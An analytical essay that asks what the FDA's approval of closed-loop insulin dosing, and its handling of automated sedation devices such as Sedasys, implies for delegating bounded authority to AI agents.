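# What closed-loop drug delivery implies for delegating authority to AI agents

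## What does a closed-loop dosing system decide, and how does that compare with an AI agent?

In closed-loop drug delivery, a sensor measures the patient, software computes a dose, a pump gives it, and the next measurement shows the effect. Nobody approves the individual doses. The main approved use is in diabetes, where these systems adjust insulin day and night for people who wear a glucose sensor and a pump. Companies now give similar permission to AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by operating other software. Regulators have already let insulin software act on a patient's body without a person approving each action, which raises the questions of what made that acceptable and whether the same conditions could hold for agents. The answers depend largely on what each kind of system does by itself.

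In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the pancreatic cells that secrete insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the person has to take insulin to stay alive. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, which is blood glucose low enough to be dangerous, conventionally below 70 mg/dL. Kovatchev, in *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018), describes this as a lifelong optimisation problem of keeping glucose down without raising the risk of hypoglycaemia. People without automation have to work out their own doses at every meal and often at night.

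### Once round the loop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides every device of this kind into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. The diagram in its 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, also shows the patient as a separate block, because the loop closes only through the patient's body. In an insulin system, the actuator is a pump and the control algorithm is the dosing controller, the software that turns measurements into doses.

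A sensor under the skin takes a glucose reading every one to five minutes, according to Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*. The controller usually doses every five minutes. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, and glucose takes time to get there from the blood. In most of the studies Kovatchev reviewed, glucose in the fluid lagged behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. The controller's latest reading is therefore slightly out of date, and the error is largest when glucose changes quickly, after a meal or during exercise.

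The controller combines that reading with the recent trend and the record of insulin already given. Most systems forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead and aim for a target between 87 and 180 mg/dL, according to the review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. Most controllers use one of two designs. Proportional-integral-derivative control (PID) adds three terms, which represent the present gap between glucose and target, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast glucose is changing. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to predict glucose under different doses, then picks the dose that should keep glucose nearest the target over the coming hours. It repeats the calculation five minutes later with a new reading.

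The type of algorithm probably matters less than how well the manufacturer has tuned it. In theory MPC should do better than PID, because it can act before glucose leaves the target range, and there is some evidence that it does. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which MPC kept people in the target range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. But it also cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials in which the best commercial system for time in range was the MiniMed 780G, which runs a variant of PID. That ranking is indirect, because no randomised trial has compared the commercial systems directly (Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues, 2026, *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes*).

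The pump then delivers a small amount of rapid-acting insulin under the skin. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues put the onset at 10 to 15 minutes and the peak at one to two hours. At one reading every five minutes, the controller processes another 12 to 24 readings before a single dose reaches full strength. If it used only glucose readings, it would detect little change at first and keep adding insulin. It therefore has to track insulin on board, which is the insulin already delivered that has not yet finished acting. According to the German and Austrian guideline *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, the Omnipod 5 counts what remains from corrections, meal doses and its own automatic deliveries, and the user sets how long insulin is assumed to last, from two to six hours. A system that carries only insulin cannot take back a dose and can only withhold the next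 one.

The FDA lists other loops with the same structure, including machines that adjust an anaesthetic according to exhaled gas or brain activity, and ventilators that adjust oxygen according to the patient's oxygen saturation. Other systems on the list adjust the infusion of fluids or blood-pressure drugs according to measured blood pressure, or warm or cool a patient according to body temperature.

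### What the software does alone, and what people keep

Every automated system controls background insulin, the low, continuous supply that a healthy pancreas provides between meals. The controller raises, lowers or stops this supply, and the wearer may never notice. Current systems also give corrections, which are extra insulin for glucose that is too high or heading that way. Some systems add corrections to the stream of small doses, and others give them as separate boluses (single larger doses). The MiniMed 780G can deliver a correction every five minutes, while Tandem's Control-IQ does so at 60-minute intervals, according to *Evaluating Insulin Delivery Systems Using Dynamic Glucose Region Plots*.

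Some controllers also retune themselves, again without anyone approving the changes. The 780G bases its background rates and its estimate of the wearer's insulin sensitivity largely on data from the previous five to seven days, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its baseline each time the user puts on a new pod, giving the most weight to the last 12 to 15 days.

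People still decide who uses the system, how it is set up and when to stop it. A clinician prescribes it. Maaz, Maaz and colleagues favour more automation than most, but in *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (2026) they still want specialists to set eligibility and contraindications, review cases and preserve a human override. On the 780G, the user chooses a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, an active insulin time of two to eight hours, and a ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. People also deal with equipment failures, such as a blocked or dislodged infusion site. For hospital patients, Olsen and colleagues name conditions in which staff should not continue the system, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids when insulin runs short) and the lack of anyone able to manage the device.

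A hybrid closed loop adjusts background insulin by itself but relies on the user to announce meals, usually by entering a carbohydrate count. The iLet is an exception, needing only the wearer's body weight at the start and a rough description of each meal. Because of the delay described above, insulin given only after glucose rises arrives late, but someone about to eat can predict the rise well before a sensor detects it. The user of a hybrid system therefore mostly supplies information that the controller could not otherwise have in time. This is different from approving its doses, though the phrase "a human in the loop" makes the two easy to confuse.

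The definition of a fully closed loop is less settled. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, found that the term is used to mean no meal announcements, no user input of any kind, or no human involvement even in oversight. In a roadmap summarised by Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, the research charity Breakthrough T1D calls for systems that do not require users to announce meals or activity. It grades them by the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 140 mg/dL, with thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%, and allows less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL.

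In January 2026 Lal and colleagues knew of no commercial system cleared for use without meal announcements, and in October Isaacs still described current systems as dependent on them. So far, glucose control seems to worsen moderately when users stop announcing meals. In a trial of the open-source system AndroidAPS, one group stopped for 12 weeks and spent 66% of the time in range, against 69% for those who continued. The drop was larger with a newer algorithm, MiniMed Vivera. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that 24 adults averaged 82.3% with full announcements and 73.8% with none, though time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2 to 0.3% throughout. Those adults already had tight glucose control, so the result may not apply to people with poorer control. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a 26-week trial of a fully closed system,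 CamAPS HX, in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes.

### From the Biostator to the systems of 2026

The idea dates from the 1970s, when researchers measured glucose in a vein and infused insulin and glucose the same way. Kovatchev identifies the refrigerator-sized Biostator of 1977 as the first commercial device. Wearable versions needed portable pumps and under-the-skin sensors, which arrived around 2000. People with diabetes and their families built working wearable systems from consumer hardware and open-source code years before companies sold them.

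On September 28, 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes. Medtronic (2016) called it the world's first approved hybrid closed loop. The system adjusted only background insulin, and the FDA's announcement said that users still had to request meal doses manually.

The second date is December 13, 2019, when the FDA created a new class of device at the request of Tandem Diabetes Care, the maker of Control-IQ. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which put the class into federal regulations on March 14, 2022, defines the controller as a device that automatically calculates drug doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them. The dosing software thus became a separately regulated product that can work with different sensors and pumps, and later products of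 its type must meet the same requirements. Control-IQ was also the first system the FDA approved to give corrections automatically, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Tandem's closed-loop artificial pancreas to automatically control insulin doses*.

The main systems on sale in 2026 are the MiniMed 780G, Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX, along with the iLet and the newer twiist. Treatment standards now list automated delivery as the preferred option for anyone with type 1 diabetes who can use it safely. Its use is also spreading to type 2 diabetes, and in October 2026 the FDA cleared twiist for adults with type 2 who take insulin. On November 16, MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of its first tubeless pump.

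### An agent at work

A general-purpose agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats the repeated loop of planning, acting and observing as the defining feature. It uses "plan" to mean output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and makes no claim about understanding or intent. Software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Further software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools.

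Suppose a developer at an online shop gives an agent the goal of writing tests for a new function that applies discount codes. The model's first output is a tool call, a structured instruction to open the file containing the function. The harness carries it out and returns the file's text. On the next pass the model writes a dozen tests. The harness saves them, and the model then calls the tool that runs them. Eleven pass and one fails, because an expired code still takes ten per cent off the price. This result goes into the model's input, and the next step depends on it. If the test was wrong, the agent can correct it. If the function was wrong, the agent can report the fault or repair the function. If its credentials allow, it can also release the repaired version on the shop's live website.

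The insulin loop has the same outline, and Reid and colleagues note that chess engines and self-driving cars have such loops too. Each pass through the insulin loop starts from a glucose reading and ends in an amount of one drug, while a pass through the agent's loop can start from any text a tool returns and end in any command a tool accepts. A system's action space is the set of all actions it can take, and the agent's depends on which tools and credentials somebody has connected.

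### Capability and delegated authority

The developer in the example asked for tests. The agent's capability to repair the function, or to release it to customers, does not determine whether it is allowed to do so. That depends on its delegated authority, which is permission to act without approval of each action, within stated limits and with someone answerable.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally separates an agent's capabilities from its authority. Its capabilities are the set of all actions it can technically produce, given its model, tools and credentials. The person or organisation it works for declares a second set, the ceiling on its authority, and what the agent may do at any moment must lie within that ceiling. Neither new capabilities nor a job description expands this second set. A research agent might be able to compose a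 valid order to a stockbroker without having permission to place it.

Other work on agents describes how narrowly authority can be delegated. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a kind of contract that fixes who acts for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) limits permissions to single operations, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. It also requires that an agent handing part of its task to another agent pass on only the access needed for that part. Designers also have to decide how much freedom to grant overall, and in what steps.

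An insulin controller can do almost nothing beyond what it is permitted to do. It is allowed to command a pump, and it can't rewrite the prescription or order a different drug because its manufacturer didn't build in those actions. An AI agent can usually do far more than any one task requires, so someone has to specify which actions it may take.

Five features of closed-loop insulin delivery are candidates for what made the delegation approvable:

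1. The action space is narrow, since the controller can only raise, lower or stop the delivery of one drug.
2. Feedback is continuous, with a new reading every few minutes that reflects the doses already given.
3. Outcomes are measurable, because glucose is a number with an agreed target band, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL.
4. Hard limits, which sit outside the dosing calculation and which that calculation cannot change, cap how much insulin the system may deliver.
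5. Trials came in stages, from simulation through supervised studies to ordinary life at home.

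## What did regulators require before software could dose insulin?

The FDA's requirements for insulin-dosing software are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, and its reasons for allowing the first product of this type onto the market are in a decision memorandum on Tandem's Control-IQ. These documents are the most direct evidence of what made the delegation acceptable to the FDA, though the agency may have asked for more than safety needed. They only partly match the five features, which the FDA never published as a list.

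### From the highest-risk class to the middle one

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Any new type of device starts in class III, whatever its risk. The FDA explains in the rule that devices not on sale before May 28, 1976 enter this class automatically and stay there until the FDA moves them.

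If a device has no similar product to be compared with, its maker can ask the FDA to reclassify it through a De Novo request. Tandem filed one for Control-IQ on July 15, 2019. The FDA granted it 151 days later, in December, and placed the new device type in class II.

To put a device in class II, the FDA has to find that general controls are too weak by themselves, but that enough is known about the device to write special controls that make up the difference. A device can meet this standard even if it could kill someone, as an insulin controller could by giving an overdose. The decision therefore depended partly on whether somebody could list the ways an insulin controller could hurt people and name a measure against each.

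The move also gave every company after Tandem an easier route to market, called premarket notification or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Insulet's SmartAdjust, the controller in the Omnipod 5, took this route, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose followed in February 2026, according to a clearance letter republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. A product that doesn't meet the special controls drops back into class III. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry also rules out review by accredited third parties, so the FDA examines each controller itself.

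### What Tandem had to show

The rule first requires clinical data on the device in the people and situations it is meant for, covering every use the manufacturer wants to claim. According to the Control-IQ memorandum, Tandem's pivotal trial (the study of a finished device on which approval mainly rests) followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, at seven US sites. For six months, 112 of them used Control-IQ and the other 56 used a pump and a sensor without automation. Average time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. By the end, time below 70 mg/dL was 1.58% with Control-IQ and 2.25% without it. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but one Control-IQ user developed diabetic ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed.

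The pivotal trial also exposed two software faults, each of which halted the study for a time. One wrongly stopped background insulin and triggered unwarranted corrections, so several people received too much insulin, though none came to harm. The other, caused by incomplete requests for a meal or correction dose, wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 participants, one of whom developed ketosis, a milder build-up of the same acids. Tandem patched both faults during the study. The FDA authorised the product after seeing how the faults had affected people and how the company had fixed them.

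The FDA acknowledged that the 168-person trial was too small to measure rare events and that most participants were richer and better educated than the average user. There were 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketosis with Control-IQ and 2 without, but home meters recorded almost the same number of high ketone readings in the two groups (14 and 15). The FDA couldn't tell whether the device or the reporting explained the gap. It also called time in range "not a validated surrogate marker" for clinical outcomes in diabetes.

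The FDA approved the device anyway and ordered a study to follow at least 1,354 users for a year, counting cases of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis each month. When Tandem extended Control-IQ to children aged 6 to 13 in June 2020, the FDA required the study to cover them too, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology*. Graham, Mueller and colleagues describe the resulting study, which compared the monthly reports with historical rates. The rule lets the FDA demand such data whenever it considers them necessary, so a company allowed to sell a device may also have to keep looking for rare harms.

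The remaining requirements concern use, connections and records:

- A human factors study has to show that an intended user can operate the device safely. Tandem tested 60 people in simulated use, after giving them the same training that customers would get.
- Therapy has to stay safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. Tests must show that the system handles and logs whatever went wrong in between.
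- The controller has to store its commands and the confirmations it receives, along with malfunctions, alarms, acknowledgements and lost connections. Tandem's software also records every calculation the algorithm makes, at five-minute intervals, and every key the user presses.
- The manufacturer needs a plan, agreed with the makers of connected devices, for who reports adverse events, handles complaints and investigates.
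- The label has to name the compatible drugs and any population for which the device is unsafe. It must rule out use in children except where evidence supports it.

The first Control-IQ label limited the system to two brands of insulin and to users aged 14 and over. It also warned against use by anyone who was under six, weighed less than 55 pounds or needed less than 10 units of insulin a day, because the algorithm could not operate safely below those values.

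The FDA justified these requirements with a table of twelve risks. In shortened form:

| Risk to health | What the manufacturer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate drug delivery | Clinical data, software validation, user training, drug information on the label |
| Worse or different performance in children | Clinical data in children, contraindications and warnings |
| Inability to handle drugs that act differently | Clinical data, drug information on the label, training, human factors testing |
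| Incompatible connected devices | Validated communication, limits on which devices may connect |
| Connected devices that perform too poorly | Performance specifications, validated communication, limits on which devices may connect |
| Malfunctions or injuries that never reach the manufacturer | A plan assigning responsibilities after sale |
| Hidden software flaws | Software validation, validated communication, tested risk controls |
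| Lost communication | Tested risk controls, validated communication |
| Insecure data transmission | Validated communication |
| Incorrect operation by the user | Human factors testing, training, a list of compatible devices, warnings |
| Inability to find the cause of a malfunction | Validated logging |
| Electromagnetic interference | Electrical, electromagnetic and wireless testing |

Five of the twelve risks in the table arise in the connections between devices or in the connected devices themselves. Two more concern what people learn after something has gone wrong. The quality of the dosing calculation matters a great deal, but it accounts for less of the table than an outsider might expect.

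### Known errors in the sensor

A controller under this rule may take glucose readings only from sensors the FDA has cleared for that purpose, and may command only pumps the FDA has cleared for outside control, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The pumps have a separate class II rule, the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022). The FDA authorised the Dexcom G6 sensor in March 2018, and Tandem's trial then paired the G6 with a pump that had its own authorisation. The FDA had therefore already examined both the sensor and the pump when it considered the controller.

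The controller rule sets no numerical standard for good dosing. Its usual wording is that something must be "appropriate, as determined by FDA". By contrast, the sensor rule, the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), requires a manufacturer to show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of a laboratory blood measurement. For readings below 70 mg/dL, more than 85% must be within 15 mg/dL. In the adult study, no reading above 180 mg/dL may coincide with a blood value below 70 mg/dL, an error that could lead a controller to give insulin to someone who already has too much. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute.

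A sensor could still pass if nearly 30% of its readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL were more than 15% off. But the designer of a controller knows roughly how wrong the readings can be and can account for those errors.

The FDA also has a separate category for sensors that people may use to choose their own doses but that automated systems may not use. Its *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists products from Abbott and Bigfoot Biomedical in this category. The FDA doesn't explain the split in the entry, but it offers a plausible reason in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, where it says that a sensor accurate enough for stand-alone use may be too inaccurate for a closed loop. A person who sees an odd reading can check it with a finger-prick before acting.

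### Learning how the patient responds

The 2023 guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach if that approach satisfies the law. The guidance is useful here because it explains how the FDA thinks about closed loops in general.

The FDA groups the hazards by source. Some come from the patient, because people respond differently to the same treatment and one person's response changes with illness, time of day, meals or other drugs. Others come from the device, through noisy sensors, delays, broken connections, cyberattacks or a supplier's change to a part. The rest come from how people use the device, and include automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that GE asked the FDA to add sensors that drift out of calibration,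 Medtronic asked it to add sensors that fail, and the FDA included both.

Most of the FDA's advice on patient hazards is about learning how the body behaves before trusting software to control it. The agency recommends that manufacturers establish how the controlled variable responds to the treatment, how long the response takes, and how much it varies between people and over time. They should also look for side effects, such as the fall in blood pressure that anaesthetics cause. If two loops will run on the same patient, such as one for blood pressure and one for depth of anaesthesia, the manufacturer should work out how each disturbs the other.

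Manufacturers can then put much of this knowledge into a mathematical model and test the device on simulated patients. The FDA expects the model used for testing to generally differ from the one used to design the controller, and to include more of the body's responses. It also recommends checking the model's predictions against data that wasn't used to build it. Otherwise a controller could do well in simulation only because the simulated patient was based on the same mistaken assumptions as the controller.

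In one example from the FDA's guidance, a clinical study tested a rule under which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour, and a manufacturer builds a controller that applies the same rule far more often. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer examine how the faster rate affects the patient and the device's safety. The same concern applies to AI agents, because evidence that a procedure works at human speed does not automatically cover software that runs it many times faster.

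The guidance is least detailed on machine learning, the technology closest to AI agents. The FDA explicitly declines to give specific recommendations and tells manufacturers to discuss such designs with it individually. It does ask them to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to explain how well the data represent the intended patients, but it gives them little idea of what would be good enough.

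### What the list of five leaves out

This record supports the five features unevenly. The controller rule includes a narrow action space in its definition of the device. The sensor rule supports continuous feedback by forbidding data gaps large enough to stop a connected device from working as intended. Measurable outcomes are less well supported than the list suggests, because the FDA had doubts about time in range. The controller rule sets no maximum dose and leaves such limits to general wording about risk control. It also doesn't prescribe stages of testing, which the FDA had covered in separate guidance in 2012.

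The documents also contain six conditions that the list omits. The most basic is a known model of the system under control. Researchers can describe how insulin lowers glucose with equations and check them against patients. Nobody has a comparable model for most of what a general-purpose agent acts on. If the coding agent at the online shop releases its repaired discount function, the result depends on the rest of the shop's software, the payment company and thousands of customers. Developers test changes on a private copy of a website, which reproduces the software fairly well but leaves out the customers. That may be enough for narrow jobs in a closed software environment, but it won't be enough for an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

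Agents also lack cleared components to connect to. An agent's tools are its sensors, and they return web pages, emails and files, usually with no stated error rate. Some of that text may come from a person trying to mislead the agent. For some tools, such as an account balance lookup, a company could specify how current and accurate the answer has to be, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a web search.

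The FDA also limits permission to defined groups of users, and has added groups one at a time. It extended permission for Control-IQ to children aged 2 to 5 in November 2023, after a randomised trial in 102 children of that age, according to Innolitics. Control-IQ+ gained an indication for use in pregnancy in April 2026. HCPLive (2026) reports that the supporting trial found 12.6 percentage points more time in the tighter glucose range used in pregnancy, about three extra hours a day, and that the connected sensor must also be suitable for pregnancy. Insulet's controller needed a separate study before the FDA cleared it for type 2 diabetes.

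Even a new brand of insulin required a trial. In 2025 Tandem added the faster-acting Lyumjev to the label without changing the listed dosing features. The clearance lists no new software testing, but the FDA relied on a 13-week study of 179 people (FDA, 2025). The clearance also included a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make agreed changes later without a new submission. Tandem's plan covers only updates to the label once a compatible pump has clearance. Developers of AI agents offer one model to lawyers, nurses and schoolchildren at once, and may replace it a few months later. Under the insulin rules, either step would require new evidence.

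Regulators did not require a "fallback" by name, but they did require therapy to stay safe when communication breaks down. In effect, the device must have a simpler and safer state to switch to when something fails. An agent that loses a tool halfway through a task needs something similar, and stopping may not be safe if it has already changed half the records in a database.

Logging is probably the easiest of the six to copy. An agent's harness already handles every tool call, so it can store each command and result much as an insulin controller does. Explaining a failure from those logs is harder. Control-IQ's records include the calculation behind each dose, which an engineer can repeat and check. An engineer who reruns a language model's calculation will find billions of numbers but no readable reason for the action.

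The remaining requirement is a named responsible party. An insulin system may combine one company's software with another's sensor and a third's pump, so before the product goes on sale the FDA requires a plan for who will investigate and report problems. An agent can involve even more parties, including the model's developer, the maker of the harness, the suppliers of the tools and the business that provides the credentials. Nothing technical prevents them from signing a similar plan. The FDA could insist on one because Tandem could not sell the controller without the agency's permission.

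## Which of these conditions actually did the work?

Insulin delivery is only one success, so it can't show which of its conditions mattered. The FDA might have approved Control-IQ with a looser sensor standard or a smaller trial, but there is no way to test that. The next best test is to look at similar devices that did worse. Anaesthesia has several, because engineers have spent decades trying to automate propofol delivery. Propofol is a fast-acting drug that doctors use for both light sedation and full anaesthesia.

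### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine made by Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson. It gave adults propofol to sedate them during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. Propofol's US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, because a slightly excessive dose can stop a patient's breathing. Ethicon wanted gastroenterologists and nurses to be able to give the drug without an anaesthetist.

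According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician entered a dose rate, and the software calculated a loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the entered rate, which it never raised by itself. Sensors tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The patient also squeezed a handset in response to a sound or vibration, and the software restricted dose increases according to these responses. If oxygen started to fall or breathing slowed, the software paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped, the software halted the drug until a clinician restarted it.

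The loop also controlled only part of the dosing. Clinicians could press a button for an extra dose, and in the main trial they did so in 77% of colonoscopies. The software blocked an extra dose only within 90 seconds of the previous one. If a clinician pressed the button while the patient wasn't breathing, the software would display a warning but still give the drug.

Ethicon first tested Sedasys on 96 patients in two steps. Anaesthesiologists ran the machine in the first step, and a doctor and nurse ran it in the second with an anaesthesiologist present. In 2007, a trial of 1,000 patients without an anaesthesiologist compared Sedasys with the sedatives that nurses normally gave. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% had a spell of low oxygen with Sedasys and 15% without it. But 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. That difference could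 be due to chance, but the FDA took it seriously.

An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approval with conditions. But the FDA told Ethicon in February 2010 that the device was not approvable, and formally refused it that October. One of the main objections was that the trial had not compared Sedasys with propofol given by anaesthesia-trained clinicians, so the FDA couldn't tell how much risk the new arrangement added (The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*). The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal when the agency agreed to review the application again (The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*).

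The FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, three years after Europe and Canada. It required special training for users and an anaesthesia professional on site, ready to respond to an emergency. Two follow-up studies could have led the FDA to drop the on-site rule. One was to enrol 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would have kept the rule in place. The other was to enrol 7,430, and two rescues by an anaesthesia professional would also have kept it. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. The alarm study had reached 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

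Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Ethicon abandoned it in March 2016. The company said safety had nothing to do with the decision, according to Ready (2016) in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*. NCSES, a US government statistics centre, attributes the withdrawal to weak demand in its *Case study*. Only a handful of American hospitals bought the machine. Anaesthesiologists opposed it, it suited few procedures, and it couldn't increase a dose. Mahmoud and Mason (2018) add in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* that it dosed too slowly for busy endoscopy clinics. In the early studies, the average procedure took under seven minutes, and the loading dose alone took three.

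The on-site rule probably hurt Sedasys too. One anaesthetist could have covered several rooms, but clinics without an anaesthetist, which had the most to gain from Sedasys, couldn't use it at all.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Closed-loop propofol for general anaesthesia has a clearer target than Sedasys had. A monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into a number, the bispectral index, which falls as anaesthesia deepens, and the controller adjusts the infusion to keep the index near a set value. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, describes a pooled analysis of 17 trials and 1,898 patients in which closed-loop control increased time near the target by 17.6% compared with manual adjustment. It also reduced the time patients spent too deeply anaesthetised, without increasing the time they spent too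 lightly anaesthetised.

These results have not led to a product in the way the insulin trials did. In 2015 the review *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* described every closed-loop anaesthesia system of this type as a prototype, with neither FDA approval nor the CE mark needed for sale in the EU. When the FDA approved a different kind of anaesthesia loop from GE Healthcare in 2022, the company said no other manufacturer had such an approval for general anaesthesia (Fierce Healthcare's *GE Healthcare gets FDA nod for software that automates anesthesia delivery*). That suggests the US still had no approved propofol loop. It is less clear whether Europe has approved one since 2015.

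*Robotic Anesthesia* (2014) blames regulation alone and claims that no performance or safety problems remain. This seems too generous, since good average results across many research systems don't establish that any one product is safe. But American caution does extend beyond closed loops. In target-controlled infusion, a pump uses a mathematical model to maintain an estimated drug concentration, with no feedback from the patient. Mahmoud and Mason call it routine in many other countries, but *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* still listed it as unapproved in the US in 2022.

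GE's Et Control, which automates the delivery of anaesthetic gas, is the closest thing to a clear success in anaesthesia. The anaesthetist remains in charge and sets target concentrations of oxygen and anaesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath, while the software makes what the FDA calls "multiple, limited adjustments" to the gas supply. The FDA approved it for adults on March 17, 2022, twelve years after its European release.

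| | Control-IQ (insulin) | Sedasys (propofol sedation) | Propofol anaesthesia loops | Et Control (anaesthetic gas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow action space | Yes | Yes, could only hold, cut or stop the set rate | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous feedback | Glucose | Oxygen, breathing, responsiveness | Brain activity | Exhaled gas |
| Single numerical target | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on dosing | Yes | Yes, but loose on extra doses | Vary by system | Yes |
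| Evidence | Staged trials of one product | Staged trials of one product | 17 pooled trials | Years of use abroad before US approval |
| Who may give the drug without the device | The patient | Anaesthesia-trained staff | Anaesthesia-trained staff | Anaesthesia-trained staff |
| Specialist during use | None | On site | In the room | In the room |
| Result in the US | Approved 2019, widely used | Refused 2010, approved 2013, dropped 2016 | No sign of approval by 2022 | Approved 2022 |

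### What insulin had that sedation lacked

The top half of the table separates the cases poorly. Sedasys had a narrow action space, continuous feedback, dosing limits and staged trials, and the FDA still refused it at first. It lacked a single numerical target, which may have counted against it, but the propofol anaesthesia loops have one and don't seem to have fared better.

The rows on people distinguish Control-IQ from Sedasys much better. An adult with type 1 diabetes is allowed to choose an insulin dose at home without asking anyone, so Control-IQ took over decisions that its user already had the authority to make. Sedasys would have given a new group of professionals access to a drug they were not allowed to use under its label. The FDA's first stated concern was that the cases of over-deep sedation did not justify widening access. Its other two were about whether Ethicon's training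 would prepare these professionals to handle an emergency. All three concerns were mainly about who would use the machine, and better dosing software would have resolved them only if it had prevented over-deep sedation altogether.

Insulin errors are also easier for a layperson to correct than sedation errors. Someone with low glucose can usually eat sugar, and a parent or partner can help. A sedated patient who stops breathing needs someone with airway skills within minutes. Sedasys could stop the propofol and increase the oxygen, but it couldn't open the patient's airway.

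Both differences matter for AI agents. An agent that sorts its user's files is doing something the user is already allowed to do, and the user can probably undo a mistake. An agent that lets an untrained person prepare a company's audited accounts is closer to Sedasys, because that person lacks the authority to do the work and the knowledge to spot an error.

### What a count of trials can show

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, identified 8,532 AI trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026 and classed 184 of them as semi-autonomous or closed-loop. Of those, 125 were about glucose and 10 about anaesthesia or sedation. The rest included breathing support, blood pressure control and nerve stimulation. Rokach concludes that closed loops have gained a foothold almost exclusively where a stable physiological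 signal can provide continuous feedback.

The count shows where researchers are trying this kind of automation, but not whether the signal is the reason. Hospitals also measure oxygen saturation and blood pressure continuously, yet neither has anything like 125 trials. Rokach also credits three decades of control engineering and an established FDA route to market. That route could explain much of the cluster, because companies run trials where they expect to be able to sell something. A registry also doesn't record the loops that nobody attempted because they lacked a signal.

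The numbers are also rough. Language models did most of the classifying, and people reviewed the disputed cases. Rokach counts three closed-loop systems in endocrinology in one passage, but 125 or about 130 glucose trials elsewhere. The search found 10 anaesthesia trials, but Eichhorn describes 17, so it probably missed some, perhaps because their registrations never mention AI. Glucose trials would still dominate if the count were off by dozens.

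One registered trial is testing a system with more authority over dosing than any approved anaesthesia product. The system uses reinforcement learning, which learns a dosing policy from feedback, to control the anaesthetic ciprofol during surgical abortion. No anaesthesiologist takes part in its dosing decisions. In the comparison group, experienced anaesthesiologists control the dosing, a comparison the FDA faulted the Sedasys trial for lacking.

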